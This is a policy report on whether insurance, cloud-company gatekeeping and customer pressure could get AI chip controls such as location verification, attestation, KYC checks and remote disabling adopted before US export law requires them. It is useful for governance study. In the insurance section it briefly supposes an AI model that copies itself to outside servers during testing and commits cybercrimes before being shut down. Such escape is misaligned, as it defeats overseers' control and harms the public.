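# Can insurers, cloud companies and business customers get AI compute controls adopted before the law requires them?

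## What compute controls are, who could ask for them, and what the law requires

Compute controls are technical features and procedures that show or limit where AI chips are, who uses them, and for what. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. The most capable AI systems get nearly all of their compute from a few families of specialized chips, which companies buy by the tens of thousands and run in warehouse-sized data centers. Chips are physical, expensive, and marked with serial numbers, so they are much easier to track than the data and algorithms that also go into an AI system. People who want to govern AI have therefore often started with the chips. Some want to keep a rival state from building advanced systems, and some worry about what those systems could do no matter who controls them.

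A government can order compute controls, and private companies can ask for them too, at least in principle. An insurer could refuse to cover a data center that can't account for its chips. A cloud company could turn away customers who won't disclose their owners, and a hospital could require its supplier to prove which machine handled the hospital's records. How far this pressure can go before a law compels anyone depends on who can ask for which controls and on how much the law already requires.

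### From chip designer to business customer

Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, designs them and pays a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers. The servers go to a data center, whose operator supplies the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out time on the servers over the internet. Their customers include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models on the chips and sell access to those models to ordinary businesses.

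The chip designer has the most technical control. It writes the firmware, the low-level software a chip needs to start, and can put a feature into every chip it sells. It can also attach conditions to warranties and updates. But it often can't see directly who the final buyer is, because many chips reach their users through server makers and distributors. The server maker has the buyer's name and delivery address and can ask for a signed statement of where the machines are going, though the statement is reliable only if the buyer is honest.

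The data center operator controls physical access. It can count the machines or let an inspector in to count them, but an operator that only leases space typically can't see what its tenant runs. The cloud company usually knows who holds the account, who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also close the account, which gives it some power to enforce its conditions. AI developers write usage rules for their own customers, and the largest developers rent so much computing capacity that cloud companies and chip designers have good reason to accommodate them. The business customer buys a model's output and may not know which chip produced it. If it wants something from the hardware, it has to ask the developer, which has to ask the cloud company, which has to ask the chip designer.

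Insurers and lenders stand beside this chain, and can attach a condition at any step where somebody needs cover or a loan.

The chain is sometimes much shorter. Google designs its own AI chips, houses them, rents them out and trains its own models on them. Where Nvidia and a cloud company would write a condition into a contract, Google's managers decide it themselves, and outsiders have little chance to bargain over it.

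### The main controls, and what each is for

Some controls depend on features of the chip. Location verification checks which country or region a chip is in, usually by timing its replies to servers at known locations. Attestation is a chip's statement of its identity and the software it runs, signed with a key stored inside it. Confidential computing runs a workload in a protected area of the chip so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Remote disabling, which critics call a kill switch, would let a chip's designer or a government turn it off, for instance after a theft.

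Other controls are mostly paperwork. In a know-your-customer check (KYC, a term from banking), a seller verifies a customer's identity and ownership. Reporting of large training runs means a developer or its cloud company tells an authority when someone trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. Limits on use can be contractual, such as a ban on cyberattacks, or technical, such as geofencing, which can stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

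These controls serve two policies that people often confuse. American export policy aims to keep China and other countries under a US arms embargo from obtaining advanced chips and, lately, from using them. Location verification and KYC checks for Chinese ownership mainly serve that aim. AI safety policy covers what anyone, including Americans, does with compute. Location checks would not detect someone using a chip in Virginia to design a pathogen. AI safety policy needs reports of large training runs, limits on dangerous uses and, if engineers can get it to work, attestation of what a chip is running. KYC and remote disabling could serve either policy.

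Business customers would pay for confidential computing because it keeps their data from the cloud company. But it also prevents the cloud company from looking inside a workload to see whether it breaks the rules. Customer demand for it could therefore make safety monitoring harder, unless attestation proves what software is running.

### Three levers and four degrees of compliance

An insurer can make a compute control a condition of cover, charge less to firms that have it, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. A cloud company can require controls in its contracts with customers who rent its chips, and a large one can also set conditions for its suppliers. Business customers can ask about controls in procurement questionnaires, require certificates, and add contract clauses that give them a right to audit.

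News of a new control often leaves out how far it has been adopted. The control may have shipped, meaning that the feature exists in products on sale. Operators may have switched it on. An outsider may have checked that it is on and works. Someone may also penalize its absence. Insurers and cloud companies can do this as well as governments, since losing an insurance policy or a cloud account can hurt as much as a fine. These steps don't have to happen in order. For example, many contracts threaten termination for misuse that no outsider checks for.

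Nvidia's confidential computing shows how wide the gap between the lower degrees of adoption can be. Nvidia has built the feature into its main data center chips since the H100, announced in 2022, but it is off by default. An operator has to enable it, on a server whose central processor supports a matching feature. Millions of chips have therefore shipped with the control, but that number doesn't show how many workloads it protects.

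### American law before November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, American export law did not cover renting out chips, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

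In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule would have covered data centers in the United States. No final rule seems to have followed. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and for some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

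That same month, on May 8, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered chip before its export. License holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in an unauthorized location, had an unauthorized user or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip.

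The bill also had a second stage. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would assess further mechanisms, including ways to verify workloads and ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would then have up to two years to require any it judged appropriate. Although the bill was about smuggling, it contained the beginnings of workload attestation and remote disabling, two controls that matter for safety.

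By the following summer most of those beginnings were gone. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a much longer version as an addition to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It no longer lists workload verification among the methods to study. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. Its broad definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes location checks by timed signals, but also periodic on-site audits and periodic "attestations", which here are statements signed by people, not chips, that a trusted company can account for all its chips. An exporter might therefore be able to comply through on-site audits alone.

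Violating the amendment would still count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main export-control statute, and carry that law's penalties. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to issue a final rule. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules were plentiful. It would also have to develop incentives for the industry to adopt the mechanisms, so even this draft relies partly on voluntary adoption.

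A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026. It would give Commerce explicit authority to control remote access to chips, as it already controls their shipment. That authority would place no duty on cloud companies until Commerce used it to make rules.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on November 16 and took effect three days later. Interim final rules take effect before the public comments on them, and comments on this one are due by January 19, 2027. The accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the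 National Security Council with writing the rule.

The rule regulates cloud computing indirectly, through chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip abroad now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller gains little by not asking who will use the compute.

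Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a license if it then takes on a large Chinese tenant. Operators that already had such tenants must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

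The rule makes a real change to KYC by requiring data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. But they only have to determine whether the customer belongs to a country of concern. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies in those countries with an American parent are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

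Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, need no license, and neither does a Chinese tenant below the threshold. The largest gap is inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is never exported. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers on American soil. The group thinks ByteDance accounts for most of that, with the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, so the figure is a rough guess at best. Covering those rentals would take something like the Remote Access Security Act.

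The rule's central control also requires no new chip features. An operator can try to meet it with ownership records and a compliance department.

### The defense bill of December 2026

Three export bills are now attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names them as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act would put a compute control on chips already abroad. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three.

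As of December 9, 2026, the defense bill is not law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote the same week. The bill looks likely to pass, but in 2025 a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defense package.

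The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, and its chip security provisions may differ from the June amendment. If Congress has kept the June timetable, a final rule would come about a year after the president signs the bill. Until then, an exporter that installs location verification does so by choice or to prepare for the rule.

### Europe and California

The two best-known AI safety laws regulate developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission's power to fine such developers dates from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold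 at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework. Neither law requires controls in chips or makes cloud companies check their customers or report their customers' training runs.

A Chinese tenant can trigger American export law with a cluster far too small to reach the training-compute thresholds in safety law in any reasonable time. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the 760 H100s at the November rule's threshold would need a little over a year to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the Californian one.

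### What private pressure could still decide

| Control | Legal position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location verification | No law in force. The defense bill may require a check against diversion of exported chips, which under the June draft could be an audit |
| KYC checks | Required abroad since November 19, 2026, to find large customers from China and other embargoed countries. No general duty for cloud companies renting out chips in the United States, beyond screening against sanctions lists |
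| Reporting of large training runs | Required of developers in the EU above 10^25 operations. No duty on cloud companies |
| Limits on use | License needed abroad for large-scale supply to companies from embargoed countries. No duty on cloud companies to limit dangerous uses by anyone else |
| Attestation of chip or workload | None |
| Confidential computing | None |
| Remote disabling | None, and the June draft does not direct Commerce to require it |

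What private parties can achieve ahead of the law is fully open only for controls where the table shows no law and no bill close to passage. These are attestation, confidential computing and remote disabling, plus KYC, reporting and limits on use when a cloud company would apply them for safety reasons. Most of what export policymakers want from compute controls is already law or may be within weeks.

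Since May 2025, every chipmaker has known that Congress might mandate location verification. A company that has adopted it since then may have been responding to its customers or its insurer, or it may have been preparing for a statute, perhaps hoping to soften one. Outsiders can't easily tell which. Attestation and confidential computing are a better test of whether customers and insurers can drive adoption, because no pending mandate explains their use.

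## Theory: when insurance makes the insured take more care

An insurer loses money when a customer has an accident, so it has a reason to ask for precautions, and a compute control could be one of them. But insurance also gives the customer a reason to take less care, because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Legal scholars have argued for years, mostly about cars, workplaces and pollution, over which effect is stronger. If moral hazard is usually stronger, selling more insurance to AI companies could lead them to adopt fewer compute controls.

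### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's job, sometimes better than the government. A government agency often inspects only a small sample of the firms it oversees, and its staff don't earn more when accidents fall. An insurer has to study its customers' risks to set a price, and it loses money when it misjudges them.

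In a condensed version of the article for the Cato Institute, the two professors give two reasons an insurer would use this knowledge to prevent accidents. First, if it finds a cheap precaution, it can require it, cut its price by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its competitors. Second, once a customer has paid for a policy, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for every accident that doesn't happen.

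Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit strangers. LoJack is a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. It also deters theft of cars that don't have one, so drivers buy fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many cars gains from this wider deterrence. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often take 20 percent off the premium of a driver who installs LoJack.

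### An insurer's tools

The basic tool is the risk-based premium, a price that falls when the customer takes more care. It works much like a tax on risk. The insurer estimates how much a given control reduces expected losses and offers that amount as a discount. Each data center operator can then compare the discount with its own cost of installing the control, so the insurer doesn't have to decide whether every data center should install it.

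A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023), a survey of the theory, explains that moral hazard leads insurers to sell less than full cover. The insurer can't see everything the customer does, and a customer with nothing at stake has no reason to take precautions the insurer can't see. For a compute control, a deductible would matter most between inspections, when an operator could switch the control off unnoticed.

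Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers won't sell a policy to a company that lets staff log in with only a password. Insurers can audit a customer before the sale and monitor it afterward, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. They can also refuse to insure a customer at all.

After an accident, an insurer can refuse to pay if the customer lied on its application or broke the terms of the policy. This saves the insurer a lot of work, because it only has to look closely at the applications of customers who make a claim. But it could also leave compute controls untested. An operator could declare that attestation is running on all its chips, and risk losing its payout if that were false, without any outsider checking until something went wrong.

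Some of what insurers do goes beyond their own customers. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort insurers' regulatory activities into seven categories, including research, education and dealings with public regulators. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied for mandatory airbags.

### The case against

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, made the opposing case in 2022. They named Ben-Shahar and Logue's idea the "regulation thesis" and objected to what its supporters count as success. They argue that most of an insurer's tools exist to limit the moral hazard that insurance creates. If an insured company ends up as careful as an uninsured one, the insurer has only offset that moral hazard. To count as regulation, insurance has to reduce harm below what it would have been if nobody had bought insurance.

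Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurance often makes the insured take more care, partly because of competition. Suppose an insurer spends heavily to find out which chip controls prevent accidents, and persuades its customers to install them. It would lose the return on that research if competitors, who could use the results without paying for them, offered those safer customers a lower price. It would also lose out if some customers decided they no longer needed insurance, as they might.

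In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) agree that each insurer gains in the short term from making its own customers safer. But they argue that the industry as a whole has a long-term interest in keeping risk up, because without risk insurers would have nothing to sell. This is less convincing for AI catastrophes than for car theft, since a single catastrophe could ruin the insurers that covered it.

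A more practical problem is that a liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, rather than for the harm itself, and good lawyers can reduce that amount without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who keep investigators' findings away from the company that suffered the breach, so that no one can use the findings to prove negligence. A compute control that logs what each chip was running would help investigators after an accident, but it would also help people suing the company that kept the log, so a liability insurer might prefer a customer that keeps no log.

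Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply these doubts to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. Based on the record of cyber insurance, they expect that liability insurers mostly won't set prices that reward AI companies for reducing safety risks.

### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how both sides could be right. They are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

Suppose a compute control would cost an AI developer $2 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion harm to outsiders from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average the control would prevent $25 million of harm a year, far more than it costs. But the developer has only $300 million in assets and can't lose more than that. The control is therefore worth only 0.5 percent of $300 million, or $1.5 million a year, to the developer's owners, so they don't buy it. A company with too few assets to pay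 for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof.

Now suppose the developer has liability insurance, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. With a coverage limit of $50 million, the premium is $500,000 without the control and $250,000 with it. With that $250,000 discount, the control is worth $1.75 million to the developer, which is still less than it costs. With a limit of $500 million, the discount is $2.5 million and the control is worth $4 million, so the developer buys the control.

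| Developer's insurance | Saving on its own assets | Saving on premium | Total saving | Does it buy the $2 million control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million | No |
| $50 million policy, priced on risk | $1.5 million | $250,000 | $1.75 million | No |
| $500 million policy, priced on risk | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| $500 million policy, same premium with or without the control | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million | No |

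The developer buys the control only if the policy limit exceeds $100 million. An insurer could not justify discounts larger than those, because no insurer can measure exactly how much a control helps. A $500 million policy leaves some room for error, since the developer buys the control as long as the insurer passes on more than a fifth of the savings.

If the premium is the same with or without the control, as in the table's last row, the policy does not improve safety. It does not reduce safety either, but only because a $5 billion harm would wipe out the developer with or without insurance. Moral hazard appears when the harm is smaller. Suppose a developer with $600 million in assets faces a $500 million harm, with the same control and the same probabilities. Without insurance, the control saves the developer $2.5 million a year, so it pays for the control. With a $500 million policy at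 a fixed premium, the control saves it nothing, so it stops paying for the control.

Even in the successful case, the developer with $300 million has no selfish reason to buy a $500 million policy, because after a disaster the insurer's money would go to the victims and the owners would still lose their $300 million. Economists therefore usually treat judgment-proofness as an argument for compulsory insurance. A lender, a cloud company or a large customer could also require the policy by contract, but most of the $5 billion harm would fall on other people, so it isn't obvious why any of them would insist on such a high limit.

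The policy also doesn't make the developer value the control at close to the full $25 million. An essay in Noema gives an extreme example of this problem, an AI accident that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. The essay recommends punitive damages instead.

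### Trout's framework: what insurance can correct

Cristian Trout has made the most detailed attempt to work out when insurance reduces harm, but he has a stake in the answer. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that helps insurers price AI risk and provide cover for it. AIUC would probably gain from any law that made AI insurance more common, though not all of Trout's conclusions favor it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) states that two research organizations supported the work, that AIUC did not pay for it, and that he finished the research before he joined the company. But he has also worked for AIUC as a consultant and wrote an article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, with its two co-founders.

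Trout accepts Abraham and Schwarcz's test and asks about insurance's net regulatory effect, which is the harm it prevents minus the harm it adds through moral hazard. He begins with an ideal world in which everyone is rational and well informed, and courts make companies pay for all the harm they cause. Companies there already take the right amount of care, up to the point where another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm, so insurance could only make things worse. Insurance can reduce harm only where something has distorted companies' incentives and insurers are better placed than the companies to correct the distortion.

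Judgment-proofness is the standard example of such a distortion, but Trout finds several more:

- Safety research costs a lot up front and competitors can copy the results, so each company does too little of it.
- Companies in an industry share a reputation. One company's accident can turn the public against all of them, yet each would rather leave the cost of prevention to the others.
- A company that is running out of money may worry more about going broke next year than about a lawsuit that may never come.
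- Governments tend to rescue important industries and help the victims of disasters, so companies can expect taxpayers to bear part of the cost.
- People tend to treat very unlikely disasters as impossible, and managers who keep a post for a few years have little reason to prevent an accident that may be decades away.

An insurer can correct some of these problems for three reasons. It has no stake in which of its customers wins the most market share. If it covers most of an industry, it gets back much of what it spends on safety research. And regulators require it to prepare for rare disasters. Under European Union rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, so it should fail no more than once in 200 years.

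### Why catastrophes that hurt strangers come first

Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how large and rare they are. When a product hurts its own buyers, they complain, leave bad reviews and buy from someone else, so the seller has good reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. Bystanders can't put that pressure on the seller, so the main reason to avoid harming them is the threat of having to pay damages, which insurance can strengthen or weaken.

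Companies also learn what to fix from small, frequent accidents. Catastrophes, which Trout defines as losses above $100 million, are too rare for that, and they are the accidents people are most inclined to ignore. He therefore expects the most from insurance against catastrophes that hurt third parties, such as a nuclear meltdown or a large oil spill. His AI example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

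Research on pollution gives Trout some support. In studies he cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it, or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against rare and serious pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, reduced harm. But a storage tank is much easier to insure than an AI model, because engineers understand how tanks leak and an inspector can look at one.

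### What decides whether it works

A distortion creates room for improvement, but according to Trout, whether insurers use that room depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

Insurers study large customers most closely, because studying one company with a big policy costs less than studying a thousand small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more scrutiny. The developer in the worked example also starts to buy the control at that limit, but this is a coincidence.

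Insurers do worse when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because the careless customer may no longer exist when the claims arrive. They also struggle when the technology or the law changes quickly, and when criminals cause the loss. Trout himself writes that insurers "will never replace the police." The weakness with criminals is serious for compute controls because customer checks and limits on use are mainly meant to stop people who want to do harm.

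Insurance is more likely to make a company take care when liability is clear and strict. If the company has to pay whether or not it was negligent, its insurer gains little from hiding evidence of negligence and more from preventing the accident. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then save money by keeping common practice lax, and it might oppose a new control at one company because it would make its other customers look careless.

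Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record of getting the insured to take more care. Their customers share one another's losses, so they have reason to watch one another. The mutual also returns its surplus to them. Even skeptics agree that insurers specializing in one industry, which they know well, can reduce harm. Trout also thinks an insurer with little competition will invest more in prevention, since no rival can take its safer customers away.

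### What Trout finds in frontier AI

Trout found that most leading AI developers were not judgment-proof, contrary to what he had expected. He asked which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, because that is about the most that one company could ever insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not. His figures come from mid-2025 and are already out of date. He put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion, and it has grown rapidly since then. High revenue doesn't mean that a company could pay $20 billion, but this growth suggests that judgment-proofness matters even less among the leaders than he thought.

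He thinks the race between developers matters more. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't. That guess rests on intuition rather than evidence. If losing $20 billion wouldn't change what they do, it's also hard to see why an insurance discount would. Trout's best answer is that, besides adjusting prices, an insurer can set a minimum standard for every developer it covers, so that none of them falls behind by meeting it.

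He finds the other distortions in AI too. Developers can copy each other's safety research. One "AI Three Mile Island" could turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident did with American nuclear power. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Trout sees much less for insurance to correct, and little reason for the government to step in, when small accidents hurt AI companies' own customers. This part of his argument helps his employer least, because startups like AIUC mainly sell cover for such accidents.

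### A narrow mandate

Trout doesn't expect the market to insure AI catastrophes on its own, because developers won't ask for enough cover and insurers don't want to sell it. So he compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory.

The worse one would cover many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for the new business, exclude the largest dangers, and learn from losses as they came in. The biggest technology companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies that they own and that have little reason to tell them to slow down.

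The better law would apply to a handful of leading developers and a short list of catastrophes. It would require coverage limits of at least $2 billion, bar insurers from excluding the listed harms, and rule out captives that insure only their parent. Ordinary insurers probably couldn't meet this demand. Trout estimates from conversations with them that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that supply would run out well before $2 billion. At those prices, the $500 million policy in the worked example would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, and a $2.5 million discount for a compute control would be small by comparison.

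The government would therefore push developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers sell the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no insurer wants to take alone. American nuclear plants use both arrangements. Either way, one specialized insurer would cover AI catastrophes, and with a lot of its own money at risk, it would have a strong reason to study the danger before the first disaster.

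Trout, the scholar who expects the most from insurance and who works for a company in the business, thinks that its largest benefits depend on a new law. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that insurers will get compute controls adopted before the law requires them. A mutual could in principle form without a new law, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) suggests that the government could start by signaling that it won't attack the idea. But voluntary membership invites adverse selection. The companies most in need of supervision would be the least likely to join because, as Trout argues, overconfident companies buy less insurance than they should.

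Insurance also depends on other laws, because an insurer can only pass on costs that its customer might have to pay. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. California's legislature has since passed SB 53, which doesn't focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million per violation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have made developers liable for some harms. Injured people can still sue under ordinary law, but they would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused their injury.

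### Three objections

The most serious objection to Trout's plan is that insurers can't tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Schwarcz and Wolff raise it, and Trout concedes much of it. He replies that insurers can still base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the size of a developer's operations. Developers with larger operations would pay more, which would at least slow the race. He adds that insurers can require good practices even when they can't price them.

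For compute controls, only the second reply helps. A premium based on how many chips a developer runs gives the developer a reason to run fewer chips, but no reason to install controls on them. The developer pays the same premium with or without the control, as in the last row of the table. An insurer that can't measure what attestation is worth would have to require it outright, as cyber insurers require more secure logins. It could do so only if it had a reliable way to check that the attestation was real.

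Another worry is that insurers would lobby to keep their customers' liability low. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people push back against such lobbying, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from the insurance lobby. That finding may not apply to a mutual owned by the world's richest technology companies, since the insurance industry had no such mutual at the time.

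Finally, private regulation could crowd out public regulation, because a government that relies on insurers may never build its own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously and leaves it unresolved, but he notes that private and public regulation sometimes support each other. For example, insurers promoted the airbag and then asked the government to require it.

### Three policyholders and their losses

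Trout writes about safety measures in general and does not discuss compute controls, so applying his framework to them is this report's inference. Three kinds of customer might buy insurance connected with AI chips: a data center that insures the chips, a developer that insures its liability, and a business that insures its use of AI. A compute control could reduce some loss for each of them, but only the developer's losses include the large harms to outsiders that AI safety policy is meant to prevent.

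A data center's property policy covers its chips against dangers such as fire, flooding and theft. Location verification or remote disabling would make a stolen chip easier to find or harder to use, much as LoJack does for cars, and if enough chips had such a feature, thieves might avoid even the chips without one. An insurer could reasonably offer a discount for that, but it would probably be small, because a fire can destroy far more chips than a thief can carry. Export officials are also mostly worried about things other than theft. An operator that secretly sells its chips to a Chinese company has been paid for them, so it has no loss to claim. And the property insurer has no reason to care if a tenant uses the chips to plan a cyberattack, because that doesn't damage them.

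A developer's liability policy is much closer to the harms Trout has in mind. Customer checks and limits on use could make it harder for criminals to use the developer's models. Confidential computing could stop someone with access to a server from stealing a model's weights. Attestation could show that a chip was running only approved software, which might expose a model running where it shouldn't. These controls could all reduce the developer's losses, provided a court would hold it liable and its policy didn't exclude the harm.

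However, many of these controls have to run on machines that the developer doesn't own. If a model escapes to outside servers, the attestation that could detect it has to run on those servers, and their owners get no discount on the developer's policy. An insurer that covered both the developer and the large cloud companies would have a reason to ask all of them for the control. Trout's mutual, with only a few developers as members, would cover the cloud business of Google, Microsoft or Amazon only if the law defined its members and their risks broadly enough.

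The main risks to a business that uses AI are wrong answers, leaks of confidential data and claims that the AI copied someone's work. No compute control makes a model's answers more accurate. Confidential computing would reduce the risk of leaks, since it keeps the cloud company's staff from reading the data. But the business doesn't control the chips, so it can only get this protection by choosing a supplier that offers it, and its policy may be too small for an insurer to spend much time on that choice. An insurer could still offer a discount to hospitals, for example, that choose such a supplier, although a hospital that worries about its patients' records already has a good reason to choose one.

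## Theory: when cloud companies and chipmakers restrict themselves

A cloud company owns the chips, so it can stop a risky use by refusing the customer, while an insurer can only make a chip operator's behavior more expensive. Legal scholars have a theory of when companies that can refuse customers will do so, and when the law has to make them.

### Gatekeepers

Accountants and bankers rarely commit their clients' frauds, but many frauds can't go ahead without them. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such people liable. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation from the wrongdoer. A bank that won't sell a dubious company's shares is one, and so is a cloud company that won't rent chips to someone planning a cyberattack.

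Kraakman set four conditions for compelling a gatekeeper to act, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) later applied them to internet companies. First, the misconduct must be serious, and penalties that are practical to impose must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough incentive to step in voluntarily. Third, it must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

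These are conditions for a law, but they also help to judge what can happen without one. Private pressure is enough only if gatekeepers already have good reasons to act, and even a willing gatekeeper achieves little if the wrongdoer can use a less strict one. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that the success of gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers."

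Gatekeepers' work can also be more or less demanding. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. A cloud company acts as a bouncer when it checks customers for Chinese ownership and as a whistleblower when it reports a large training run. It could be a chaperone only to its biggest customers, such as the leading AI developers, because it knows something about their work.

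The AI supply chain has several possible gatekeepers, which isn't necessarily an advantage. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law article about securities fraud, argues that each gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on the others, and that gaps open up when each supplies only part of the service. In the AI supply chain, a server maker knows the delivery address and a cloud company knows the tenant. If each assumes the other has done the checking, a front company can satisfy both.

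### Four roles for cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how gatekeeping would work for what it calls compute providers, meaning cloud companies and firms that run large data centers for their own use. It gives these providers four roles.

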